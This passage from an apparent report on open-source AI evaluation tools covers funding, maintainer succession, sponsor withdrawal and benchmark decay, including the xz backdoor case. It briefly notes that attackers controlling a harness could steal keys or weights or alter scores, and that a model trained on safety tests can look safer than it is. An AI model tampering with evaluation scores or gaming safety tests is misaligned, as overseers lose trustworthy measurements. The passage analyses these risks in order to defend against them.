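AISI had contracted Arcadia Impact to manage the repository since January 2025. By that autumn, Arcadia had delivered work worth about £110,000 and had sometimes also paid contractors from its own budget. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, Arcadia said it had asked AISI to pay for three full-time-equivalent staff, up from 1.5. It got enough for 1.2 because of budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax. The contract for September to November 2025 was worth £53,000.

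Users had complained of slow replies, so Arcadia had set targets. Maintainers were to respond to new pull requests and deal with most bugs within three days, and to answer follow-up messages within 24 hours. From past data, Arcadia estimated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time required at least 68 hours of engineers' work, presumably per week, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The estimate left out further growth and the occasional urgent request from an important user, which needed an answer within a day.

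Users also told Arcadia that they had to repeat quality checks because they didn't trust some of the implementations. Some evaluations had stopped working when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of `datasets`, which also broke benchmarks in the EleutherAI harness. But several contributors praised the maintainers' speed, and one said that reviews usually came within 24 hours. Arcadia had asked for these statements to support its request, so they probably overrepresent satisfied people.

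Arcadia asked for and received $50,000 to get through the three months. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a fund he distributes, and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should support the project in the long run. The money was enough for about three full-time staff that autumn, but it was a one-off grant, and the number of evaluations kept growing.

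### The move to a register

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. An author now keeps the code in their own repository and submits a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals lists the evaluation in a public register, with instructions for running it. The evaluations already in the collection stay there and work as before.

The maintainers gave two reasons. First, all the evaluations shared one package, so their dependencies could conflict. Fixing the dependency versions would keep results stable but make the conflicts worse. Second, users wanted reliable evaluations, but requiring lengthy checks before accepting each one discouraged people from sharing them. Helm, a tool for installing software on server clusters, had earlier replaced its central collection with a register for similar reasons.

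The maintainers have also limited who can change the existing code. According to the notes to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, the project now accepts pull requests only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can file an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it. The logs make reports easier to check, but the approval rule may turn away useful help. A first-time contributor wrote the Ministral-3 adapter for the EleutherAI harness, and a similar newcomer to inspect-evals would now need approval first. The notes don't mention AI-generated submissions, so blaming the policy on them would be a guess.

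By then Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, had taken over the project from Arcadia, which it still maintains. Jay, its head of technology and standards, had mentioned in an online comment that a restructure was under way while Arcadia still ran the repository. The release notes credit AISI, Arcadia and the Vector Institute with helping to found the project, but list no current funder.

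### What the register moves to authors

The register solves the problem of shared dependencies because users install each evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another. It also greatly shortens the maintainers' queue. Authors must meet four technical requirements to get a listing, including using Inspect and pinning the versions of any outside files. The register will show users the results of most quality checks but won't use them to block a listing.

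Most of the remaining work moves to authors, who now have to fix bugs, answer users, adapt to new versions of Inspect and rerun tests after each change. They know their benchmarks better than a central team does, and it is clear who should act when one breaks, which avoids some of the waiting in the volunteer's dilemma. But they have little reason to keep maintaining them once they have published the paper. In 2025, Arcadia argued for Inspect Evals on the grounds that people would otherwise have to use "unmaintained research code from individual repos". Some registered evaluations may end up that way, though the common format should make them easier for someone else to repair.

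Dividing updates among evaluation authors may even increase the total work. Suppose a new version of Inspect requires a change to 30 evaluations, and it takes two hours to understand the change and 15 minutes to apply it to each one. A central maintainer would need 9.5 hours, while 30 separate authors would need 67.5 hours between them, and some won't do it at all. Good instructions or an automatic conversion tool would narrow the gap.

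Users take on some work too. They have to judge each evaluation's quality themselves, and anyone who wants to run 20 evaluations may have to install 20 packages with conflicting dependencies. Inspect Evals is considering minimum standards for listings and a quality score for each evaluation. A regular automatic test would also show users which evaluations still run.

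## Dependence on one or two maintainers, and what happens when they leave

Curl's seven maintainers could share the work when they were overloaded, and could even stop taking security reports for a month. Many projects have only one or two people who know the code well. If they leave, users can still download the software, but there may be nobody able to review a pull request or publish a release.

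In 1994, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a fake report of Guido van Rossum's death to the mailing list for Python, the programming language he created. The employee had just attended a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this story to introduce the truck factor, the smallest number of developers who would have to quit (or be hit by a truck) before a project is in serious trouble.

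### How to compute a truck factor

Avelino and colleagues start from a project's commits, which are the recorded changes to its code. They give each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 for the developer who created the file and 0 for everyone else. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number other people have made. Creating a file raises the score almost as much as making seven later changes, and other people's changes slowly lower it. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software. A developer counts as an author of a file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file, so a file can have several authors.

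The algorithm then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

Suppose a library has ten files. Ana is the only author of six, and Ben and Chloe are each the only author of two. Removing Ana leaves only four files with an author, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is 1. If Ben had written one of Ana's six files instead, removing her would leave exactly half the files with an author, so the algorithm would also remove Ben. The truck factor would then be 2, although the project would be hardly any safer.

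Of 133 popular projects on GitHub, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and 31% had a truck factor of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57. Avelino and colleagues asked the projects' developers about the results. Leaving out unclear answers, developers of 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that their algorithm had identified the main developers. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed said that someone else could take over.

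### What the number misses

The score is slow to reflect a change of maintainer. Suppose a developer creates a file, changes it 20 times and leaves. Under the formula, a successor must make about 17 changes to count as an author, and the creator still counts as one until the successor has made about 40. Developers of nine projects rejected the algorithm's list of main developers, and six of them said other people now ran the project.

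The method also treats all files as equally important. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included its thousands of installation recipes, which many people had written. Without the recipes, its truck factor was 2. This could easily happen with an evaluation harness too. If 100 people have each contributed a few benchmarks, its truck factor may be high even though only one person understands the code that runs them all.

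Commits also show only who wrote the code. A project may have five authors but only one person with the password needed to publish a release. A developer who commits AI-generated code may not know it well, and *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) investigates how this affects estimates of the truck factor.

A simpler measure is the share of recent commits that each developer wrote, which at least avoids counting people who left years ago. Frank Nagle and colleagues used it in *Census III of Free and Open Source Software* (2024), a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used packages. In 17% of the leading projects outside npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, one developer wrote more than 80% of the commits in 2023. In 40%, one or two developers did.

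### How often projects recover

Developers who said someone else could take over their projects were sometimes right. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) traced the histories of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. It counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one, and a project as abandoned by its core developers once everyone in its truck factor had gone. This had happened to 315 projects, or 16%, most often in the first two years of development.

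Of the 315 abandoned projects, 128 recovered, meaning that at least one new person wrote enough code to join the core developers. In 86% of the recoveries, only one person did. About 64% of the recoveries came in the first year after the core developers left and 23% in the second, so roughly 26% of the abandoned projects recovered in the first year and about 13% of the remaining ones did in the second. The second figure may be somewhat low because two years had not yet passed since some projects lost their core developers. Even so, a project is probably most likely to find a new maintainer in the first year after the old one leaves.

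The 16% figure has errors in both directions. Some core developers return after a long absence, and 18% of core developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of dormant scientific software, cites other research that found the same pattern. In the other direction, the definition misses projects where everyone stops at once, because no later commit shows that the core developers have gone. Avelino and colleagues also left out projects whose owners had labelled them unmaintained.

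A "not recovered" project isn't always dead either. The 187 projects in this group had a median of 126 further commits from people who never became core developers, and some of these people may have been keeping the project going well. Recovered projects were younger and had fewer commits when their core developers left, but part of this difference may come from the measure, because a newcomer to a small, young project needs fewer changes to overtake the previous authors.

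These were among the most popular projects in six programming languages, so the recovery rate may differ for a small research library. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, a 2025 study that grew out of a catalogue of maintained scientific software, gives some reason for optimism.

### What the rescuers reported

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the people who had taken over, and 33 replied. Just over half said they took over because they used the software, 16% wanted to stop the project from dying, and 13% were paid to contribute. These answers suggest that the best place to look for a new maintainer is among the heaviest users.

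Of the surveyed developers who had revived abandoned projects, 41% said that friendly and active owners or members had helped them. Many of these developers had arrived before the old maintainers left, and in 52% of the recoveries all the new core developers were earlier contributors. One respondent said that the existing maintainer's responsiveness was the main reason they had kept contributing. A maintainer who answers newcomers' questions therefore also improves the chance that someone will take over later, although this is hard to do with a long queue.

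The most common barrier was lack of time, which 26% mentioned. Another 19% had trouble getting access to the main repository, sometimes because the only people who could grant it had disappeared. The true share is probably higher, since the survey reached only people who had succeeded, and someone who never got access may have made a fork or given up. A maintainer can prevent this by giving a second person access before leaving, but that person could then do a lot of damage.

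### The xz attack

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it for years, unpaid and largely alone. The software engineer Russ Cox used public records to reconstruct the attack that followed in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful patches. The following spring, other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. In June 2022 Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code without Collin's approval, and published a release that March.

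In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems it would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in late March because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers use.

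Jia Tan looked like the typical person who rescues a project, a single existing contributor who has time when the maintainer has none. The commit history made xz look safer, because a second developer now knew the code. The complaints worked because Collin was behind and did need help, so an attacker could use the same approach on many other projects.

Alignment tools would be worth attacking too. Researchers run evaluation harnesses on machines that hold API keys and sometimes the weights of unreleased models. An attacker who controlled a harness might be able to steal the keys or weights, or quietly change a model's scores.

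### How TransformerLens changed hands

TransformerLens has changed maintainers three times without such trouble. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic and took many of its main features from Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers used internally. In an early version of the documentation, he explained that he wanted as little delay as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. He also wanted to make his own research "easier and more fun".

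Nanda later stepped back from TransformerLens, and an older project page on ecosyste.ms credits him as the creator and Joseph Bloom as the maintainer. At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with almost 15 years' experience, to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer writes that he began part-time in April. He also removed a recently added component from the library, which left him with less code to maintain, and directed its users to SAELens, Bloom's separate library.

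In August 2023, Meyer had already received $50,000 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supported many AI safety researchers. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list the grant in the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024. Meyer says he became more involved in AI safety during the nine months before version 2.0, which fits the date of the grant. The fund may therefore have helped bring in a maintainer for TransformerLens before anyone knew the library would need him.

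By 2025 Meyer needed more money, this time to redesign the library. He asked for donations on Manifund, which Arcadia later used for Inspect Evals. He sought $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for Fabian, a mentee who had been contributing for about a year. If donors gave the full $30,000, he could manage the library for the rest of 2025.

Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and Manifund lists a gift of $13,000 from him, so a single donor funded all of the first two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit from the work, though he would not gain financially. Another commenter said that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR, Apollo Research and the safety group Redwood Research. At Meyer's requested rate, a year of his time would have cost $60,000, or about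 $120 for each of those repositories.

In a later update, Meyer reported that a test version was out and that full-time development was funded until the end of the year, but he didn't name the funder. He needed to step back early in 2026, and Jonah Larson became the main maintainer in February. Larson had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job, and had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and contributed to it since that autumn. He released version 3.0 on 17 April 2026 and wrote that Meyer had been "an invaluable resource" while Larson was finishing it.

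### Less work for the next maintainer

With version 3.0, the maintainers no longer have to rebuild each new architecture inside the library. The new system, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's own code for the model. An adapter identifies the parts of that code, such as the attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier words. The library then attaches hooks to those parts so that researchers can read or change the activations there. The hooks have the same names in every model, so an experiment written for one model can often run on another.

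One adapter covers every model with the same architecture. Version 3.0 has 48 adapters and supports about 9,000 models, or almost 190 per adapter. According to Meyer's appeal page on Manifund, version 2 supported 200 models. Most of the 9,000 are probably variants of a few popular designs, so the number of architectures is a better measure of how much more researchers can study. Still, the maintainers may not have to do anything when someone publishes another variant.

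The redesign also makes the work easier to hand over. The new adapter tests let reviewers rely less on memory to spot mistakes. Larson wants to document the process well enough that contributors can add an architecture without knowing TransformerBridge's internals. If that works, users who need a particular model could do much of the work themselves.

This reduction in work will take time. Larson expects to keep the old loading system throughout version 3, so for now he has two systems to maintain. At its release, version 3.0 lacked the old options for splitting a model across several processors, which matter to people who study large models. The library now also depends more closely on Hugging Face's code, so someone may need to repair the adapter if Hugging Face rearranges a model.

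The redesign took more than a year, during which the old version still needed fixes. That would have been hard to do in spare evenings, which is a good reason to pay maintainers for more than urgent repairs. Having one person lead such a large change was also risky. If Meyer had left suddenly halfway through, his successor would have inherited a working old library and an unfinished new one that few people understood.

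### Why this succession worked

Larson had contributed for several months before he took over from Meyer, who answered his questions afterwards. The test version existed by the time of the handover, and Meyer had said it covered 90% of what people used version 2 for. Larson could finish a design that already worked. The code was also in a shared GitHub account for the project, so he didn't need to fork it or track down a missing owner.

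The xz and TransformerLens cases suggest that knowing a new maintainer from outside the project helps more than a long trial. Collin knew Jia Tan only through xz, where Jia Tan contributed for about 17 months before publishing a release. Larson became the main maintainer of TransformerLens within months of his first contribution, but Meyer already knew him from an earlier job.

Choosing someone you know is safer, but it limits who can take over. People who first contributed after the core developers had left helped with 48% of the recoveries Avelino and colleagues studied. A rule against strangers would have kept many of them out. The last two maintainers of TransformerLens came through personal contacts. Bloom asked Meyer, and Meyer introduced Larson to the library. A graduate student with a useful tool but few contacts among experienced engineers may not find anyone this way.

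Money helped too, but its sources were not permanent. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 when its managers decided to step back. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that they had other work they considered more valuable, and that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will mainly support early-stage projects, usually with less than $150,000, according to EA Funds. Established organisations can apply with a new project, so something like the TransformerLens redesign might qualify, but the years of repairs that follow would fit the fund's focus less well.

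TransformerLens now lists both Meyer and Larson as maintainers. Having two makes the project less likely to stop if one leaves. It also offers some protection against an attack like the one on xz, if each checks what the other releases.

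## Tools controlled by one sponsor, and what happens when it withdraws

A tool can have plenty of maintainers and still depend on one organisation if they all work there. In the year to February 2021, 67 employees of the software company Elastic each made at least ten commits to its search engine, Elasticsearch, but only three outsiders did, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024). Development could probably have continued without any one of the 67, but Elastic's managers could have moved all of them to other work in a day.

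### Who controls the tool

Domenech Burin distinguishes between hosting and collaboration. In hosting, one company controls a project's governance and intellectual property and usually employs its maintainers. Its managers decide who gets paid to work on the tool, who can merge changes (add them to the main code) and when to stop work on it. In a collaboration, several organisations share control, so a company that loses interest can withdraw its own people but can't close the project.

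The company that sponsors a tool usually owns things that an open licence doesn't cover, such as the tool's name, web address, GitHub account and any servers it runs on. If the company withdraws, others can copy the code, but they may need a new name and will have to persuade users to switch.

Company control also has advantages. Salaried maintainers can take on long or dull jobs, a single employer can make decisions quickly, and staff who use the tool every day soon find its faults. Zhang, He and Zhou (2022), in *Commercial Participation in OpenStack*, studied a large set of open-source projects for running cloud data centres. In one release, companies did between 86% and 93% of each type of development work, including bug fixes, so they did not leave the repairs to volunteers.

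### Moving staff to other work

A sponsor can withdraw without announcing it, by giving the maintainers other work. In *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined 18 versions of OpenStack and found that about 12% of the companies contributing to each version had left by the next. OpenStack has two releases a year, so about 23% leave each year. At that rate, half of any group of companies would be gone in under three years.

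Companies leave the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, more slowly. *Who Will Stop Contributing to OSS Projects?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that about 12% stopped contributing each year. One in six of those had once been core contributors, in the top fifth of companies by number of commits.

In a survey by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, developers most often said that a company withdrew because it had either achieved its goals or failed to. Maintainers can do little about either outcome. An AI company might likewise drop a research tool once it has published the research it built the tool for.

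Many departures probably do limited harm, because the companies that left OpenStack had contributed less intensively than those that stayed. The risk is greater when one company does most of the work, as in about 70% of OpenStack's projects. Quark, a networking project that the cloud company Rackspace started, has been inactive since Rackspace withdrew from it.

A dominant sponsor may also put off the people who could replace it. In a survey by Zhang, He and Zhou, 18 of 34 OpenStack developers believed that projects dominated by one company had fewer other companies taking part. One wrote that smaller contributors worry "they are free labor to the main sponsor". Projects with a dominant company did have fewer other companies and volunteers, but the company could also have become dominant because nobody else wanted to work on them. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*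 (2025) cites research suggesting that developers hesitate to join a project they see as unstable, so even a rumour of withdrawal could make a successor harder to find.

### Changing the licence

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so that programs can fetch it quickly. The company that owns it, also called Redis, wrote in 2018 that it would always keep the project's open-source licence. In March 2024 it moved new versions to more restrictive terms, saying that cloud providers were profiting from the software while the company struggled to sustain its business. Anyone could still use and develop the old versions.

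Until then, outsiders had done much of the work. Among people who made at least five commits in the year before the change, Foster found that 12 from other companies made 54% of all commits, while six Redis employees made 28%. The employees added more lines of code, but a few very large changes inflated that figure. After the change, all 12 outsiders stopped contributing, apart from a few last commits.

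Eight days after the change, former Redis contributors launched a fork called Valkey at the Linux Foundation, with their employers' support. Over the next six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors from ten companies, and 18 of them had worked on Redis before.

Redis went back to an open-source licence about a year later, but Valkey kept going. Valkey has received slightly more commits than Redis except in two months of 2025, according to RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026). RedMonk is an analyst firm whose customers include Amazon and Google, which both contribute to Valkey. Pham's *ValkeyConf 2026* (2026), a post on the project's own blog, reports that Valkey recently had its busiest quarter yet for contributions, with help from AI.

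Commit counts don't measure how many people use the software, but some large users are switching. Cloud.gov, a US government hosting platform, is requiring its Redis users to move to Valkey by 15 January 2027, according to Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026).

Valkey depends partly on Amazon. RedMonk counted 30 contributors from Amazon, far more than from any other company it could identify. Amazon's departure would hurt the project, but Amazon alone couldn't close it or change its licence.

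The programmer Drew DeVault launched a second fork, Redict, in the same month as Valkey and from the same version of Redis. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) reports that he ended it in November 2026 because he could not build a large enough community. He advised users to move to Valkey and explained how. Valkey had begun with experienced contributors on company salaries, which probably helped it more than any difference in the code or licence.

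Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved away from open-source licences since 2018, and found lasting forks of only five. Users therefore can't rely on someone to create a lasting fork. Original contributors help a fork, but they aren't essential. None of the people behind OpenTofu, a fork of the infrastructure tool Terraform, had contributed to the original, yet the fork had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in its first year.

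A licence change is probably a smaller threat to alignment tools. AI companies rarely depend on selling an evaluation harness, so they have less to gain from restricting it and are more likely to lose interest in it.

### Switching off a hosted service

When the owner of a website closes it, users can't keep using the old version as they could with Redis. The website Papers with Code linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked models on leaderboards for different tasks. It had at least 1,500 leaderboards, according to a count that is probably early. Meta, which had acquired the site, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* gives the date as 24–25 July. People discussing the closure online at the time could find no official notice.

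The address now leads to Trending Papers, a Hugging Face page, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). Codesota runs a competing leaderboard site, so it has an interest in stressing what users lost, but Trending Papers doesn't replace the old rankings by task. It lists popular papers with links to their code. The old data is still public, as Coursera notes, under a licence that allows reuse. However, the archive isn't updated with new papers, and researchers can no longer look up papers through the site's API.

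Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) had used that API in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* to find the official code for papers on three AI safety topics. Only three of the 198 matches were wrong, and the researchers knew of no other systematic tool for finding official code. The papers they studied date from before November 2024. Anyone extending the study to newer papers would have to find the code another way, perhaps with AI agents.

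Niels, a Hugging Face engineer, is trying to revive the service. He wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site, that he uses AI agents to read papers and generate leaderboards, and that for now he verifies the results himself. AI may make the new service much cheaper to run than the old one, but when he wrote, its accuracy depended on one person.

### How Gym became Gymnasium

In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a library that gives researchers a standard way to connect a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, to a simulated task. According to the Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that took over Gym, OpenAI put few resources into it after the release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. By Farama's count, more than 32,000 projects on GitHub used Gym in 2022.

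In early 2021, OpenAI gave control of the Gym repository to the volunteers who later set up Farama. They had already built PettingZoo, a similar library for tasks with several agents. Gym was in such poor condition that it often didn't install correctly. The volunteers spent more than a year and a half repairing it and writing proper documentation.

In October 2022 the maintainers of OpenAI's Gym moved development to a fork, Gymnasium, because they wanted a neutral organisation to look after it and needed permissions they didn't have on OpenAI's repository. The first version matched the latest Gym apart from the name, so users of the latest Gym had to change only one line of code. The maintainers posted a notice on Gym's page saying that it would get no more updates and asking users to switch. OpenAI had no plans to develop Gym further, so researchers didn't have to choose between competing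 versions. This matters because they need to use the same version of an environment to compare their results.

The handover went well technically. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* lists version 1.3.0 on 22 April 2026, and Farama now has 12 core members. Funding was the weak point, as volunteers had done all the work up to October 2022, when Farama was asking for donations to hire its main developers. Two years later, the notes for version 1.0 still credited a volunteer team. This history comes mostly from the people who took over, and OpenAI might describe its part differently.

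### Safety Gym and the EleutherAI harness

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to test whether agents could learn a task while avoiding hazards. It later labelled the repository an archive, with no updates expected, but the software around Safety Gym keeps changing. Safety Gym relies on mujoco-py, an unmaintained package for using a physics simulator. Farama's Gymnasium library also had old environments that relied on mujoco-py, and in June 2025 its maintainers moved them to a separate package because they were delaying support for a newer version of Python. Safety Gym's users have to do that kind of work themselves or switch to a replacement such as Safety-Gymnasium, which a group at Peking University built on Gymnasium.

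The EleutherAI harness is in better shape, with a release as recent as May 2026. Many outsiders contribute to it, but one organisation, EleutherAI, hosts it. EleutherAI began as an online group in 2020, became a nonprofit in 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff, plus about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It could move staff to other projects, as a company could, and it has far less money than OpenAI. But it has a stronger reason to keep the harness working, because building open infrastructure for AI research is one of its main activities.

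### When the sponsor's own models are tested

An AI company that controls an evaluation tool also controls how the tool scores its competitors' models. OpenAI, for example, published its Evals framework alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic developed Petri and later transferred it to another organisation.

The company's models can benefit even if nobody cheats. Its engineers probably look most closely at their own models' results, so they notice more of the faults that lower those scores. Suppose the company's model and a competitor's are equally good, and the harness has ten faults affecting each model, each of which lowers that model's score by half a point. If the engineers fix eight of the faults that affect their own model but only four of those that affect the competitor's, their model still loses one point and the competitor's loses three, so theirs appears to be two points better.

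The company also chooses which tests to include and can practise on them before its competitors see them. If it then stops maintaining a test on which its newest model does badly, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was short of staff or wanted to avoid embarrassment.

On the other hand, the company knows the right settings for its own models better than anyone else, and because the code is open, a competitor can rerun the tests and send a correction, though somebody still has to accept it. The company can make acceptance more likely by letting at least one outside maintainer merge changes, and it can publish the logs behind each score so that others can check the result. An independent tool can also produce wrong scores, as the corrupted GPQA answers in EleutherAI's harness showed.

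### Terms to agree in advance

The terms of a sponsor's withdrawal, including how much notice users will get, are easier to agree on while the sponsor still cares about the tool. Heroku, a cloud hosting company, is ending support for an old version of Valkey in stages (Heroku, 2026). It notified customers on 19 August, blocked new installations from 19 October, began forced upgrades on 19 November and will start deleting what remains after 19 December.

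Four months' notice may be enough to upgrade a database, but a researcher in the middle of a long project could need more. Finding a new maintainer could also take longer. In Avelino and colleagues' study, more than a third of the abandoned projects that recovered took over a year to do so. A sponsor that can't give a year's notice could at least pay someone to review a new maintainer's first changes.

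A notice period doesn't help if the sponsor never announces that it is leaving. OpenAI's work on Gym faded gradually, so there was no obvious day to start looking for a successor. An agreement could instead require the sponsor to appoint a new maintainer or hand the tool over if, for example, nobody reviews a pull request for six months.

The agreement should also state who will receive each of the tool's assets, including its name, web address, GitHub account, package listing and release passwords. A company that refuses to give up a name containing its brand can still promise to direct users from the old page to the successor, as Gym's maintainers did.

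The sponsor of a hosted service should publish regular copies of the data while the service is running, under a licence that allows reuse. The copies should come with the code and instructions needed to restore the service, and someone outside the company should test them. Otherwise, the first attempt to restore the service may come after everyone who understood it has left.

Redis broke a promise it had made in a 2018 blog post, which shows that a company blog post is weak protection. A contract with a funder or nonprofit is stronger. A sponsor can also hand over control before it wants to leave. Amazon transferred OpenSearch, its fork of Elasticsearch, to the Linux Foundation in September 2024, when Amazon employees were still writing most of the new code. Some sponsors will pay less for a tool they don't control. For a small library, a formal contract may not be worth the legal fees, but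 the maintainers can still give a trusted outsider access to the accounts and publish a copy of the data, which might take an afternoon.

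## How shared datasets and benchmarks decay

A published copy protects a dataset if its sponsor withdraws, but even a perfect copy can become less usable over time. Its links stop working, AI companies train models on its questions, and people pictured in it object to its use.

### Dead links and wrong answers

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files. If some links die and the download program skips them, two researchers who download the dataset a year apart will have different data under the same name. A dead address can also start working again with different content because someone else has bought the domain. A steward can publish a checksum for each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents, so that users can detect changes. Storing the files themselves is safer if copyright and privacy law allow it.

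Whole datasets go missing too. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) examined 38 face and person recognition datasets and couldn't find three of them. Two more survived only in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. None of the 38 had a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a dataset's record even after the files have moved.

Wrong answers in a benchmark are harder to notice than missing files. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they analysed, and in 6.49% of MMLU questions overall.

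AI models can now help find such errors, because when many strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer in the key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. This method misses any question where the models make the same mistake as the key, so the 5,406 questions may have more than 63 wrong answers in the key.

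A steward who corrects the answer key should give the test a new version number, since old and new scores aren't comparable. Errors in the key also limit the score a model can get by answering correctly. If 6.49% of the key were wrong, that limit would be about 93.5%. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the mistakes, probably by training on the key.

### Contamination and saturation

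A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Suppose a model could answer 60% of a 500-question test without having seen it, but has memorised the answers to 100 of the questions. It gets those 100 right and 240 of the other 400, so it scores 68%. On a safety test, a model may refuse the requests it saw in training but comply with similar ones, so it looks safer than it is.

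Researchers can check for contamination by asking a model to recite parts of the test, or by comparing its scores on the test and on new questions of the same difficulty. To prevent contamination, a steward can put the files behind a password and add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers find the files and leave them out of training. Both methods depend on other people being careful, because anyone can repost the questions without the password or the string. Private questions are better protected, but Abbas and colleagues write that there is no standard way for outsiders to test models on them, which makes it hard for Inspect Evals to obtain results.

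A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and it can no longer separate them. If one model scores 97% on 500 questions and another scores 98%, they differ by five answers. The standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so the gap could easily be chance. Comparing the models question by question, as Abbas and colleagues recommend, usually gives a more precise result. But the two models made only 25 mistakes between them, and some of those may come from errors in the answer key.

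*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer, while keeping the test data private made no clear difference. This suggests that many scores rise because models improve, and that a steward who wants a test to last should pay experts to write the questions. Once a test is saturated, the steward can release a new version with harder questions. A saturated safety test is still worth running because it can reveal when a new model does worse than its predecessors.

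### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it with most major releases.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other companies to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the bug report, so a model could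 fix the bug and still fail.

The auditors chose problems that a model had found hard, so the flaw rate across all 500 is probably lower than 59.4%. But the 82 flawed problems they found make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%.

Contamination let models pass some of the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks.

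OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. It withdrew this advice on 8 July, less than five months later, after an audit found that almost 30% of the benchmark's tests were broken (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). A steward should therefore audit a replacement before recommending it. Audits are getting easier because, OpenAI writes, better models can now inspect tests at a scale that used to be impractical.

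OpenAI had helped make the first benchmark, so retiring it meant giving up its own work. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies usually have little reason to retire a benchmark that makes their models look good.

### Safety benchmarks that do not run

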